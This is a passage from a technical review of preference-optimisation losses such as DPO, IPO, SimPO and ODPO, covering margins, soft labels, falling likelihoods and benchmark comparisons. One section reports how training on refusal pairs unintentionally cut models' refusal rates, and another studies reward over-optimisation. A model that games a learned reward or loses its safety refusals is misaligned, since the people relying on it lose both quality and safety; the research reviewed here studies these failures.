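The weight scored higher than the offset both times, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. The offset helped little, as in Meta's experiments for *Llama 2*. Chittepu and colleagues found that the offset did better than the weight for generated responses after one pass, but the two studies measure different things. In the DPO experiments, the weight also had slightly higher reward accuracy than the offset, and the two scored nearly the same on RewardBench.

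The offset may produce better responses because it keeps pushing on pairs that are already in the right order. At Δ = 2, it pushes twice as hard as the weight does, so the model moves further from the reference. If this explains the better responses, lowering β for the weighted loss could close the gap, but Chittepu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for every method.

### Soft labels and regression targets

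*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tests soft labels with DPO and IPO. The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied each soft label p, the probability that one response was better than the other. The conservative version of IPO, cIPO, replaces IPO's constant target with one proportional to 2p − 1. GIPO keeps the constant target and multiplies the loss by (2p − 1)². The table gives percentage win rates against responses from the larger PaLM 2 model. The last two datasets are versions of the planning data with fewer confident labels.

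| Data | DPO | cDPO | GDPO | IPO | cIPO | GIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 21.9 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 87.2 |
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 56.2 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Plans, skewed | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Plans, stairs | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 61.0 |

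The IPO columns directly compare a fixed regression target with a graded one. Grading the target lowered the win rate on four datasets and raised it on two. Keeping the target fixed and giving near-ties less weight did better on all six. On this evidence, the score is more useful for weighting a pair than for setting its target gap.

cDPO did worst where moderately confident labels were common, although on average it was the best at classifying preferences. The proposed explanation is that cDPO fits the training preferences too faithfully. In a toy problem with 100 options, many training examples clustered around a poor option. cDPO kept that option as the most likely one, while DPO and GDPO moved to better ones. A model that always picks its most likely response would then pick badly.

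The choice of β, rather than soft labels themselves, may explain this. The toy problem uses the equivalent of β = 1 for every policy, and a large β is meant to pull the policy strongly towards the training distribution. cDPO's gaps are also smaller than DPO's by design, so it probably needs a lower β to move the model as far. The paper's main text sweeps β only for DPO, which did best at 0.1, and GDPO, which did best at 0.3.

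GDPO's advantage may also be smaller on ordinary data. The AI rater gave most pairs in the original datasets a probability of 0.95 or more, which makes GDPO almost identical to DPO, so the researchers constructed closer pairs for these experiments. The same rater judged the final responses, so methods trained on its exact probabilities had more information about the judge than methods trained only on which response it preferred.

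Regression onto a reward model's gap has had the most prominent practical use. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with DPO and then with three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Most of the preference data were synthetic and ranked by NVIDIA's own reward model, so each pair had a reward difference. The reward-aware loss pulls each pair's gap towards that difference. The model kept improving over the three rounds, but each round also added training, so this doesn't show that regression is better than an offset or a weight.

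*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) generalises the loss by adding a scale factor η, which converts the reward model's units to those of Δ, and by letting the user choose how to measure the distance between Δ and ηd. If that distance is the KL divergence from the reward model's win probability to the trained model's, the loss differs from cDPO's only by a constant, so fitting Δ to the target ηd is equivalent to training on soft labels.

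Viano and colleagues compared offset and regression methods on UltraFeedback with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO, the offset method, came first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. It beat Distilled DPO, Fisch and colleagues' method, which regresses the gap onto the score difference with a squared loss, in all six. The reward-aware loss came first once. They tuned RDPO's trust setting on one of the three models but kept β at 0.1 for most methods, so the comparison may favour RDPO.

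They also proposed ML-RDPO, which adds a squared penalty to the DPO loss. It came first in two comparisons, which might suggest that labels and scores work best together. But at the setting they chose, the labels have almost no influence. For a score difference of 2, the push on the gap is

σ(−Δ) + 100 · (2 − Δ)

which is zero at Δ = 2.001. This is practically Distilled DPO with a larger gradient, and Adam-type optimisers mostly cancel differences in gradient size. Viano and colleagues trained Distilled DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the usual rate in their experiments, and that may explain more of the difference than the labels do.

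ML-RDPO has a practical advantage because it can use pairs without ratings. It still did better than DPO on Mistral-7B when only half the pairs had ratings.

### Clear wins or close calls

ODPO requires wider gaps for clearer preferences. *Margin Adaptive DPO* takes the opposite approach and puts more emphasis on close pairs. Its method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data. If h is that model's reward for the labelled winner minus its reward for the loser, the loss is

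−w(h) · log σ(Δ)

w(h) = σ(c · h) / σ(h) if h > −τ, and 1 otherwise

The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs, where |h| is below the threshold τ, and below 1 for easy pairs, where |h| is above it. If labels follow the reward model's probabilities, the best gap for a close pair is c · h instead of h. With h = 2 and c = 4, the best gap rises from 2 to 8.

That target exists only when a pair has labels in both directions. With one label per pair, MADPO changes the weight but does not limit the gap. For h = 2 and c = 4, the weight is 1.13, barely more than DPO's. If the label contradicts the reward model (h = −2), the weight is 0.003. Much of what the paper calls amplification therefore consists of giving almost no weight to labels that contradict the reward model.

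The formula treats strongly disputed labels differently. With τ = 7, a label with h = −8 gets the full DPO weight of 1, although the reward model is far more certain that it is wrong. The limit stops the weight from growing without bound when h is very negative. In a stress test with 30% of labels deliberately reversed, it kept gradients about as stable as DPO's. The test didn't measure response quality.

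For easy pairs, MADPO has much less effect than its description suggests. The weight on a correctly labelled pair can't fall below 0.5, and the best gap can't fall by more than log 2 (about 0.69). An easy pair with h = 10 still has a best gap of at least 9.3, even if c is zero.

The experiments fit this reading. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 97,712 human preferences between Reddit summaries, and Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting models' summaries of 1,000 posts. DPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) against the untuned model was 42% to 45%, depending on the sampling temperature. Reducing the weight of easy pairs alone raised this to 48% to 52%, while changing only the close pairs raised it to 80% to 83%. In direct comparisons, the full method beat DPO by 31 to 35 points.

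A weight that rarely exceeds DPO's by much is unlikely to produce such a large gain by itself. Removing doubtful labels is a more plausible cause, since Rafailov and colleagues found that people often disagree about summaries.

ODPO's use of wider gaps for clearer preferences makes sense if the scores are reliable and labels on near-ties are mostly noise. The model then has little to learn from near-ties, and a wide gap is safe where the preference is clear. MADPO's emphasis on close pairs makes sense if near-ties contain distinctions that the model still needs to learn, and if the reward model can recognise wrong labels by learning from many similar pairs. If the reward model can't do this, emphasising close pairs would also emphasise their labelling errors.

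The experiments on AI-labelled data mostly favour ODPO's direction, which is to learn more from strong preferences than from near-ties. Random DPO-PoP, which trained more on strong preferences, produced better responses than the iterative version, and GDPO improved on DPO by learning less from near-ties. But neither iterative DPO-PoP nor GDPO used a reward model to identify wrong labels, so they don't test MADPO's approach. *Margin Adaptive DPO* compares its method with DPO, IPO and β-DPO, but not with a score-based offset. It also doesn't test a version that drops the disputed labels and leaves every other weight at 1, which would show whether the close pairs need extra emphasis.

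## Overfitting, falling likelihood and lost skills

Papers often offer a margin or a target as a cure for overfitting, but they use the word for at least four problems. The gap Δ can keep growing on training pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Reward accuracy can stall or fall on held-out pairs while the training loss improves. The model can drift far from its starting point, which shows up as a high KL divergence. And the quality of its answers can fall while the training objective keeps improving, which researchers call over-optimisation. (Deng and colleagues' complaint that correctly ranked pairs keep too much gradient weight is closest to the growing gaps.)

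A model can have one of these problems without the others. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate even though it also raised the KL divergence from the reference model. They suspect that staying close to a weak reference model isn't worthwhile.

The table sets out what a margin in the logistic loss, a regression target and a smaller learning rate can do about each problem.

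| Problem | Logistic margin | Regression target | Smaller learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing gaps | Sets no limit and pushes harder | Sets a finite gap | Slows the growth |
| Poor held-out accuracy | Can raise accuracy, as in SimPO's γ sweep | Can help if it limits fitting to wrong labels | Can help if training would otherwise go too far |
| KL drift | Usually more at the same β | Usually less at the same β | Less for the same number of steps |
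| Over-optimisation | Can help at first, then harm | Less in one summarisation study | Can preserve skills at some cost in chat scores |

A smaller learning rate doesn't change which gap minimizes a loss. With a single label per pair, the logistic loss still keeps falling however large the gap gets, and the smaller rate only means that the gap grows less during training. None of the three determines how probable the winner should be, because these losses depend only on the difference between winner and loser.

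### How the winner can lose probability

In the earlier pair, the reference log-probabilities were −40 for the winner and −35 for the loser. If training lowers them to −45 and −50, the log-ratios are −5 and −15, so with β = 0.1 the gap is 1 and the DPO loss is 0.31. That is lower than the 0.47 in the earlier example, where the winner's log-probability rose by 2. But the model is now about 148 times less likely to write the winner than it was before training.

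Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to the parameters that the two responses share. Let a be the gradient of the winner's log-probability and b the gradient of the loser's. After one small DPO step,

change in log π(w | x) ≈ C · (‖a‖² − a·b)

change in log π(l | x) ≈ C · (a·b − ‖b‖²)

where C is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight. The difference between the two changes is C · ‖a − b‖², which is never negative, so the gap widens. But the product a·b ties each response's change to the other's gradient, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

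Suppose the winner's gradient a has length 1, the loser's gradient b has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so a·b is 1.2. The winner's log-probability changes by −0.2C and the loser's by −2.8C, so both fall while the gap widens by 2.6C. At a cosine of 0.4, the winner's log-probability would rise by 0.2C. If the winner had the longer gradient instead, both log-probabilities could rise, which is a problem when the loser is a harmful answer.

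For DPO, the margin enters these formulas only through C, so on a single pair it affects how fast the winner's probability rises or falls, but not which way it moves. IPO's squared loss makes C negative once the gap passes the target, which reverses the movement of both responses. SimPO divides each gradient by the length of its response, which helps when one response is much longer than the other. A supervised term directly rewards the model for giving the winner a high probability.

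Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries with ten losses. Under DPO and R-DPO, the log-probabilities of winners and losers both tended to fall. Under SimPO and IPO, the per-token averages did the same. Under SLiC and other losses with a supervised term, the winners' log-probabilities rose. (They ran IPO with the averaged log-probabilities in the TRL library, and report that Azar and colleagues later claimed better results from averaging.)

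Entanglement is strongest where the two responses share words. Yuan and colleagues show this with GPT-2 small and short sentiment labels. The winner's log-probability rose when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", and fell further when the shared ending was longer. They explain this by analyzing a simplified model, in which a DPO step raises the winner's probability at the word that differs but lowers it on the identical words that follow.

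### Where the lost probability goes

If the winner and loser both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the winners' average log-probability. They call it benign when the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the winner, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

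The table covers three models trained with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. It gives the preferred answer's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Winner | Loser | Winner's probability | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
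| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The largest fall in probability in the table is harmless, because Llama-3-8B only switched to other spellings of Yes. The falls that matter came from pairs of answers with similar meanings. The models had also already trained on the winning answers, so the probabilities of those answers started high and had little room to rise.

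Razin and colleagues explain these unexpected shifts in probability by looking at the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose these vectors had just two coordinates, for negation and everyday use, with No at (1, 0.5), Never at (1.2, −0.5) and Yes at (−1, 0.5). If No is the winner and Never the loser, the state moves along (−0.2, 1). This adds 0.7 to the score of Yes for every 0.3 it adds to the score of No, because the subtraction removes the negation that No and Never share.

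This only seems to contradict a theorem of Yuan and colleagues. They prove that a preferred response of one token gains probability, but their proof lets only the model's last layer change, so the internal state stays fixed.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues score how similar the model's internal representations of two responses are. They add up the model's internal vectors over the winner's tokens and over the loser's, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. On UltraFeedback, they trained separately on five groups of 512 pairs. Groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the winners' log-probability, and in the group with the lowest scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted very little, so shared wording can't be the whole explanation.

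Their safety experiment shows the practical risk. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most of them, and labeled refusals as preferred over other answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred answer. On the training prompts, DPO then cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

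Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised term prevented the fall but raised refusals less. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, so dropping those pairs directly might work nearly as well. A graded offset could also help, because if a safety classifier scored two refusals almost equally, ODPO's logarithm would give the pair almost no weight. A fixed margin would make training push them apart for longer.

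### Over-optimisation at different KL budgets

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that some fall in the winners' probability is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses before DPO starts, so the winners resemble samples from it. The average of log[π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] over such samples equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it is zero at the start and becomes negative once π differs from π_ref. For example, if two winners each have a probability of 0.5 and training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, their average log-probability falls by about 0.02. This argument applies only to the average over many winners, so a large fall on a particular pair may still do harm.

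In experiments, win rates first rose as the likelihood of the preferred responses fell, then dropped once it had fallen too far. Win rates also rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had studied such curves in ordinary RLHF. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its labels. Optimising a language model too hard against the second can lower its score from the first. For reinforcement learning, the first model's score follows

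R = d · (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

with constants a and b that depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1).

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that it would show the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. All three losses produced a hump. With a small β, which allows a large KL divergence, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The formula fitted the win rates about twice as closely as a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support the hump more than they support that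 particular formula.

The 1-billion-parameter model reached the highest KL divergences and began to over-optimise almost at once. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

Part of IPO's advantage may come from having a smaller best gap at the same β. For a 75% preference and the target of Δ = 1 used in these experiments, the best gap is 0.5 for IPO, 1.10 for DPO and 1 for the hinge. In Tang and colleagues' earlier sweeps, all the losses reached a similar peak once β was well chosen, which also suggests that IPO is easier to tune rather than higher in peak performance.

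Ordinary training statistics wouldn't have revealed the peak in win rate. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy and loss had little relation to win rate. For IPO, accuracy and win rate rose together, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared at any one model size.

Length explains only some of the damage. R-DPO's length penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the penalty may have made this pattern worse.

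Later tests suggest that offline data is part of the problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which training on fixed pairs degraded quality more than training on the model's own new samples. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, on a task that requires output in a strict format. DPO lost the format at low β, while GRPO kept it in every answer, even without a KL penalty. The comparison is uneven because GRPO received a reward of −1 for each format error, while DPO had no such signal.

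A remedy for over-optimisation doesn't always improve chat scores either. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), a variant aimed only at over-optimisation had a length-controlled win rate of 5.50% on AlpacaEval 2, against 6.29% for plain DPO. The difference is about one standard error, so the variant may have had no effect.

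### SLIME: holding up both probabilities

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, try to stop the winner's probability from falling by adding terms that act on each response separately. Let g again be the winner's average log-probability minus the loser's. With their settings, the loss adds three parts:

winner: −0.1 · log π(w | x), averaged over tokens

loser: 0.1 · softplus(−log π(t) − 1.25)^2.5, averaged over the loser's tokens t

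gap: max(0, 1.5 − g) · σ(−2.5 · (g − 1))

The winner part is a supervised loss. The loser part penalises the model when a token of the losing response becomes improbable, because losing responses also contain good grammar and sound reasoning. It uses softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of max(0, z). The penalty is 0.04 for a token with a probability of 0.29 and about 2.1 for one with a probability of 0.01. The gap part is a hinge with a fixed margin of 1.5, multiplied by a factor that weakens its effect as g passes 1.

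The margin is hard to interpret because the main text defines the gap with total log-probabilities and the appendix defines it with averages. With totals, the whole winning response has to be about 4.5 times as probable as the losing one, and differences in the probabilities of a few tokens can be enough. With averages, the winner's typical token has to be 4.5 times as probable as the loser's, which is twice the strictest ratio that Meng and colleagues published for SimPO. The loser's typical token probability would then have to be below 0.23, a range in which the loser part is already pushing it up.

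The supervised part is also weak next to the gap part. At g = 0, the gap part has a strength of 1.19, and the supervised part adds only 0.1 to the winner's side. Ignoring the loser part, the winner would still lose probability in the earlier example, where the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6. Afanasyev and Iov don't report log-probabilities, so it is unknown whether SLIME prevents the fall in practice.

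They do report chat scores for three small models trained on UltraFeedback. In MT-Bench, a judge rates answers from 1 to 10. The Arena-Hard scores are percentage win rates against answers from the instruction-tuned Gemma3-4B.

| Model | Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
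| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME has the highest MT-Bench score on all three models, but Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly. On Arena-Hard, DPO is ahead on Llama, and SLIME's leads on the other two models are within the margin of error.

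Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's collapse on Gemma as evidence that a margin alone makes a model unlearn good answers. Poor settings could also explain the collapse. Their paper lists γ = 0.2 for SimPO but no β, and they trained with the TRL library, whose SimPO trainer has had the unsuitable default β of 0.1 described earlier. With that β, the required ratio of token probabilities would be 7.4.

In the ablations on Gemma, the supervised part accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the MT-Bench score falls from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. The score is 5.74 without the loser part, 5.80 without the tapering factor and 5.90 without the hinge. The supervised loss probably helped this much because the model started as a plain pretrained model and had only brief instruction training.

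### Better chat, worse arithmetic

When Meng and colleagues added a supervised loss to SimPO, starting from the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had the opposite effect on chat scores. Later, after users reported that the released SimPO models had lost other skills, the team retrained the same model with SimPO alone at several learning rates. GSM is a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. Both were given without worked examples through a test suite called ZeroEval. All figures are percentages.

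| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The trade-off between chat performance and other skills was much worse at the higher learning rate. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model gained 18.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1.5 on arithmetic. Doubling the rate added another 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the arithmetic score by 19.6 and the general knowledge score by 7.4. Anyone choosing by the chat benchmark alone would have picked the model with the largest losses, which is the one Meng and colleagues released.

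Adding the supervised loss recovered some of the lost arithmetic accuracy. On a version of the GSM8K test with five worked examples, the original model scored 68.7%, the SimPO model 55.7%, and the model with the added loss 64.1%. But the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. The smaller learning rate seems to be the better remedy, since it kept the win rate at 44.6% and led to a smaller drop in arithmetic accuracy, although the two comparisons use different versions of the test.

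Results from other methods trained on the same data suggest that a supervised term is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving arithmetic skill. SLiC has a supervised term and kept an arithmetic score of 68.2%, but RRHF, a ranking loss that also has one, fell to 58.7%. KTO, which judges each response separately and has no supervised term, kept a score of 66.4%. The SLiC and KTO models had length-controlled win rates of only about 34%, so they may have kept their arithmetic skill because training changed them less.

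SimPO did little harm to Gemma 2 9B. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the rate that damaged Llama, it raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 71.0%. Gemma's arithmetic score stayed at 87.4%, and its general knowledge score fell from 72.7% to 71.5%. At 8 × 10⁻⁷, the win rate was 72.4% and the arithmetic score was 88.0%. Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts and the same reward model for both Llama and Gemma, and suspect that some underlying difference between the two starting models explains the different results.

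None of these runs isolates the margin's effect, because the learning-rate experiment did not include a run with γ = 0. The original four SimPO models give some indirect evidence. The table lists GSM8K accuracy in per cent, SimPO's learning rate, and the lead in average log-probability that its margin requires.

| Model | Before | DPO | IPO | SimPO | SimPO's γ/β | SimPO's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
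| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 22.2 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 22.7 | 31.5 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 50.7 | 0.56 | 10⁻⁶ |

On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO lowered the arithmetic score slightly more than SimPO did, even though DPO has no added margin. Llama-3-Base lost half its score under IPO, despite IPO's finite target. The drops under SimPO don't follow the size of the margin, since the score fell 5.9 points with the most demanding margin and 5.2 with the least demanding. They follow the learning rate more closely, but both of the higher rates were used for Llama models, so the starting model could be the cause instead.

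Meng and colleagues also mention the training data and mismatched chat templates as possible causes. Templates seem unlikely to explain the whole drop, because it persisted when they tested every model the same way with ZeroEval. They trained SimPO with γ = 0, the comparison needed here, but only on the two Mistral models, and they report only chat scores for those runs.

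## Win rates across methods and in independent tests

The main evidence that SimPO beats DPO and IPO comes from the paper that introduced it, in which Meng and colleagues trained four starting models with each method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The last row is the v0.2 setting, which used labels from the stronger reward model.

| Setting | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
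|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 20.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 35.6 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 53.7 |

SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and IPO comes last in every row. In the first four settings, the raw win rates of these three methods have standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 points. A sample of 805 questions would produce roughly that much variation, so the standard deviations probably don't include variation between training runs.

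The raw win rates are less consistent. SimPO leads DPO by 8.3 and 9.9 points on the two Mistral models and by 4.8 and 2.6 points in the first two Llama settings, but the two methods tie at 47.5% in the Llama v0.2 setting. On Arena-Hard in that same setting, IPO scores 36.6%, SimPO 36.5% and DPO 35.2%. Meng and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm matters less with a strong starting model and better preference data.

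Even a reliable lead wouldn't isolate the effect of the margin. SimPO adds γ to the loss, but it also drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and scales the rewards differently. On Mistral-Instruct, removing γ reduced SimPO's 5.3-point lead over DPO by only 1.2 points. IPO differs from DPO mainly in its squared loss, so a difference between their results is easier to attribute to the loss, provided that both had suitable settings.

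### How widely each method was tuned

Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for every method, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. They also searched three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), four of τ for IPO (0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1), and two of β and six of γ for SimPO. A full grid would contain 12 runs for DPO, 16 for IPO and 48 for SimPO. SimPO's v0.2 setting lies outside these ranges.

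Extra runs can raise a method's best score by luck. If every setting were equally good and the scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best of 48 runs would beat the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average. That is too little to explain SimPO's lead. Missing a method's best settings in the search can lower its score by much more, and this may have happened to IPO.

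*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compared eight methods in a search that took 651 GPU-days. One of its settings closely follows the SimPO paper's Mistral-Base setting, with the same pretrained model, instruction data and preference dataset. IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate there, 24.5%, about double the 11.8% reported for it in the SimPO paper. SimPO reached 23.1%, 1.6 points higher than in its own paper.

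The best τ for IPO was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value that Meng and colleagues tried. The two values are comparable only if both teams summed log-probabilities over tokens. If Meng and colleagues' code averaged them instead, as some versions of the TRL library did, a τ of 0.2 would give 200-token responses the same target as 0.001 does with summing, and they tried values both above and below 0.2. The two teams also used different training schedules and sampling temperatures, but those differences applied to SimPO as well, and its score barely changed.

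SimPO still clearly outperformed IPO on Arena-Hard in this setting, 22.3% to 15.9%. Arena-Hard does not correct for answer length, but length probably explains little of this lead. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base experiment, SimPO's Arena-Hard answers were only about 4% longer than IPO's.

### The larger search

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained two Llama models on UltraFeedback, a smaller Llama on Reddit summaries, and two Qwen 2.5 models on mathematical reasoning. The table shows percentage win rates for chat and summaries, and average percentage accuracy for mathematics over six benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

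| Test | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, length-controlled, best run | 11.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled, best run | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled, mean of best three runs | 26.2 | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 19.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
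| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |

On chat and summarization, the differences between methods are mostly within statistical error. The largest is SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, and the confidence intervals for those two scores overlap. The summarization task was probably too easy to separate the methods, since all three won more than 91% of comparisons.

The hyperparameter search on Llama 3.1 8B covered six values of β (τ for IPO) and three learning rates for both DPO and IPO, but seven values of β, one learning rate and a fixed γ/β of 0.5 for SimPO. A wider search might have raised SimPO's score. Comparing only each method's best run can also distort the ranking. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) had the highest single score on this model, 28.3%, but the mean of its best three runs was 25.7%, below those of DPO, IPO and SimPO.

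ORPO gives indirect evidence about the margin. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' version, its loss is

−log σ(β · [odds(w) − odds(l)]), where odds(y) = log[p / (1 − p)]

and p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Like SimPO, this version averages over tokens and has no reference model, but it has no margin. It matched SimPO's best score on Llama 3.2 3B and was slightly ahead on Llama 3.1 8B. In mathematics it led by 0.7 points on the smaller Qwen model and 1.3 on the larger. The odds also change how strongly training pushes on each pair, so this isn't a clean removal of γ, but it does show that a method can match SimPO without a margin.

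(ORPO does much worse in the SimPO paper, where its loss keeps a supervised term. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised training into a separate stage beforehand.)

They found larger differences between losses that compare the two responses and losses that score each response separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four comparing methods, which include DPO, IPO and SimPO, averaged 5.1 points higher than the four that score responses separately. Cal-DPO, one of the latter, uses regression targets as IPO does. It adds terms to the DPO loss that pull the winner's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the loser's towards −1/(2β). Its best run reached 23.2%, five points below IPO, so a target for the gap worked better here than separate targets for the two responses.

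The proposed explanation is that some prompts have higher average rewards than others, and a loss with separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses makes the model use capacity to remove those differences. In a toy experiment with small neural networks, a loss that compares the two responses did better only at intermediate network sizes. The smallest networks couldn't learn the harder pairs under either loss, and the largest had more capacity than they needed.

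The reference model seems to matter more when a model has had little instruction training. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1% to 5% of the instruction data, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO. This result is hard to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' suspicion that staying close to a weak reference model isn't worthwhile. With 10% of the data, every method reached at least 95% of the score it got with all the data.

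### Why tuned DPO and IPO score alike

The best settings in this search make DPO and IPO almost the same loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.003 for DPO and τ = 0.001 for IPO, far below the common default of 0.1. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the unscaled gap ρ, relative to its push at ρ = 0, calculated directly from the loss formulas.

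| Loss | ρ = −50 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 50 | ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DPO, β = 0.003 | 1.07 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IPO, τ = 0.01 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| IPO, τ = 0.001 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

At β = 0.1, DPO's gradient is almost zero by ρ = 50. At τ = 0.01, IPO reaches its target at the same point, and its gradient reverses beyond it. At the tuned settings, each loss gives every pair in this range almost the same gradient weight. The size of that weight differs between the two losses, but Adam largely cancels the difference.

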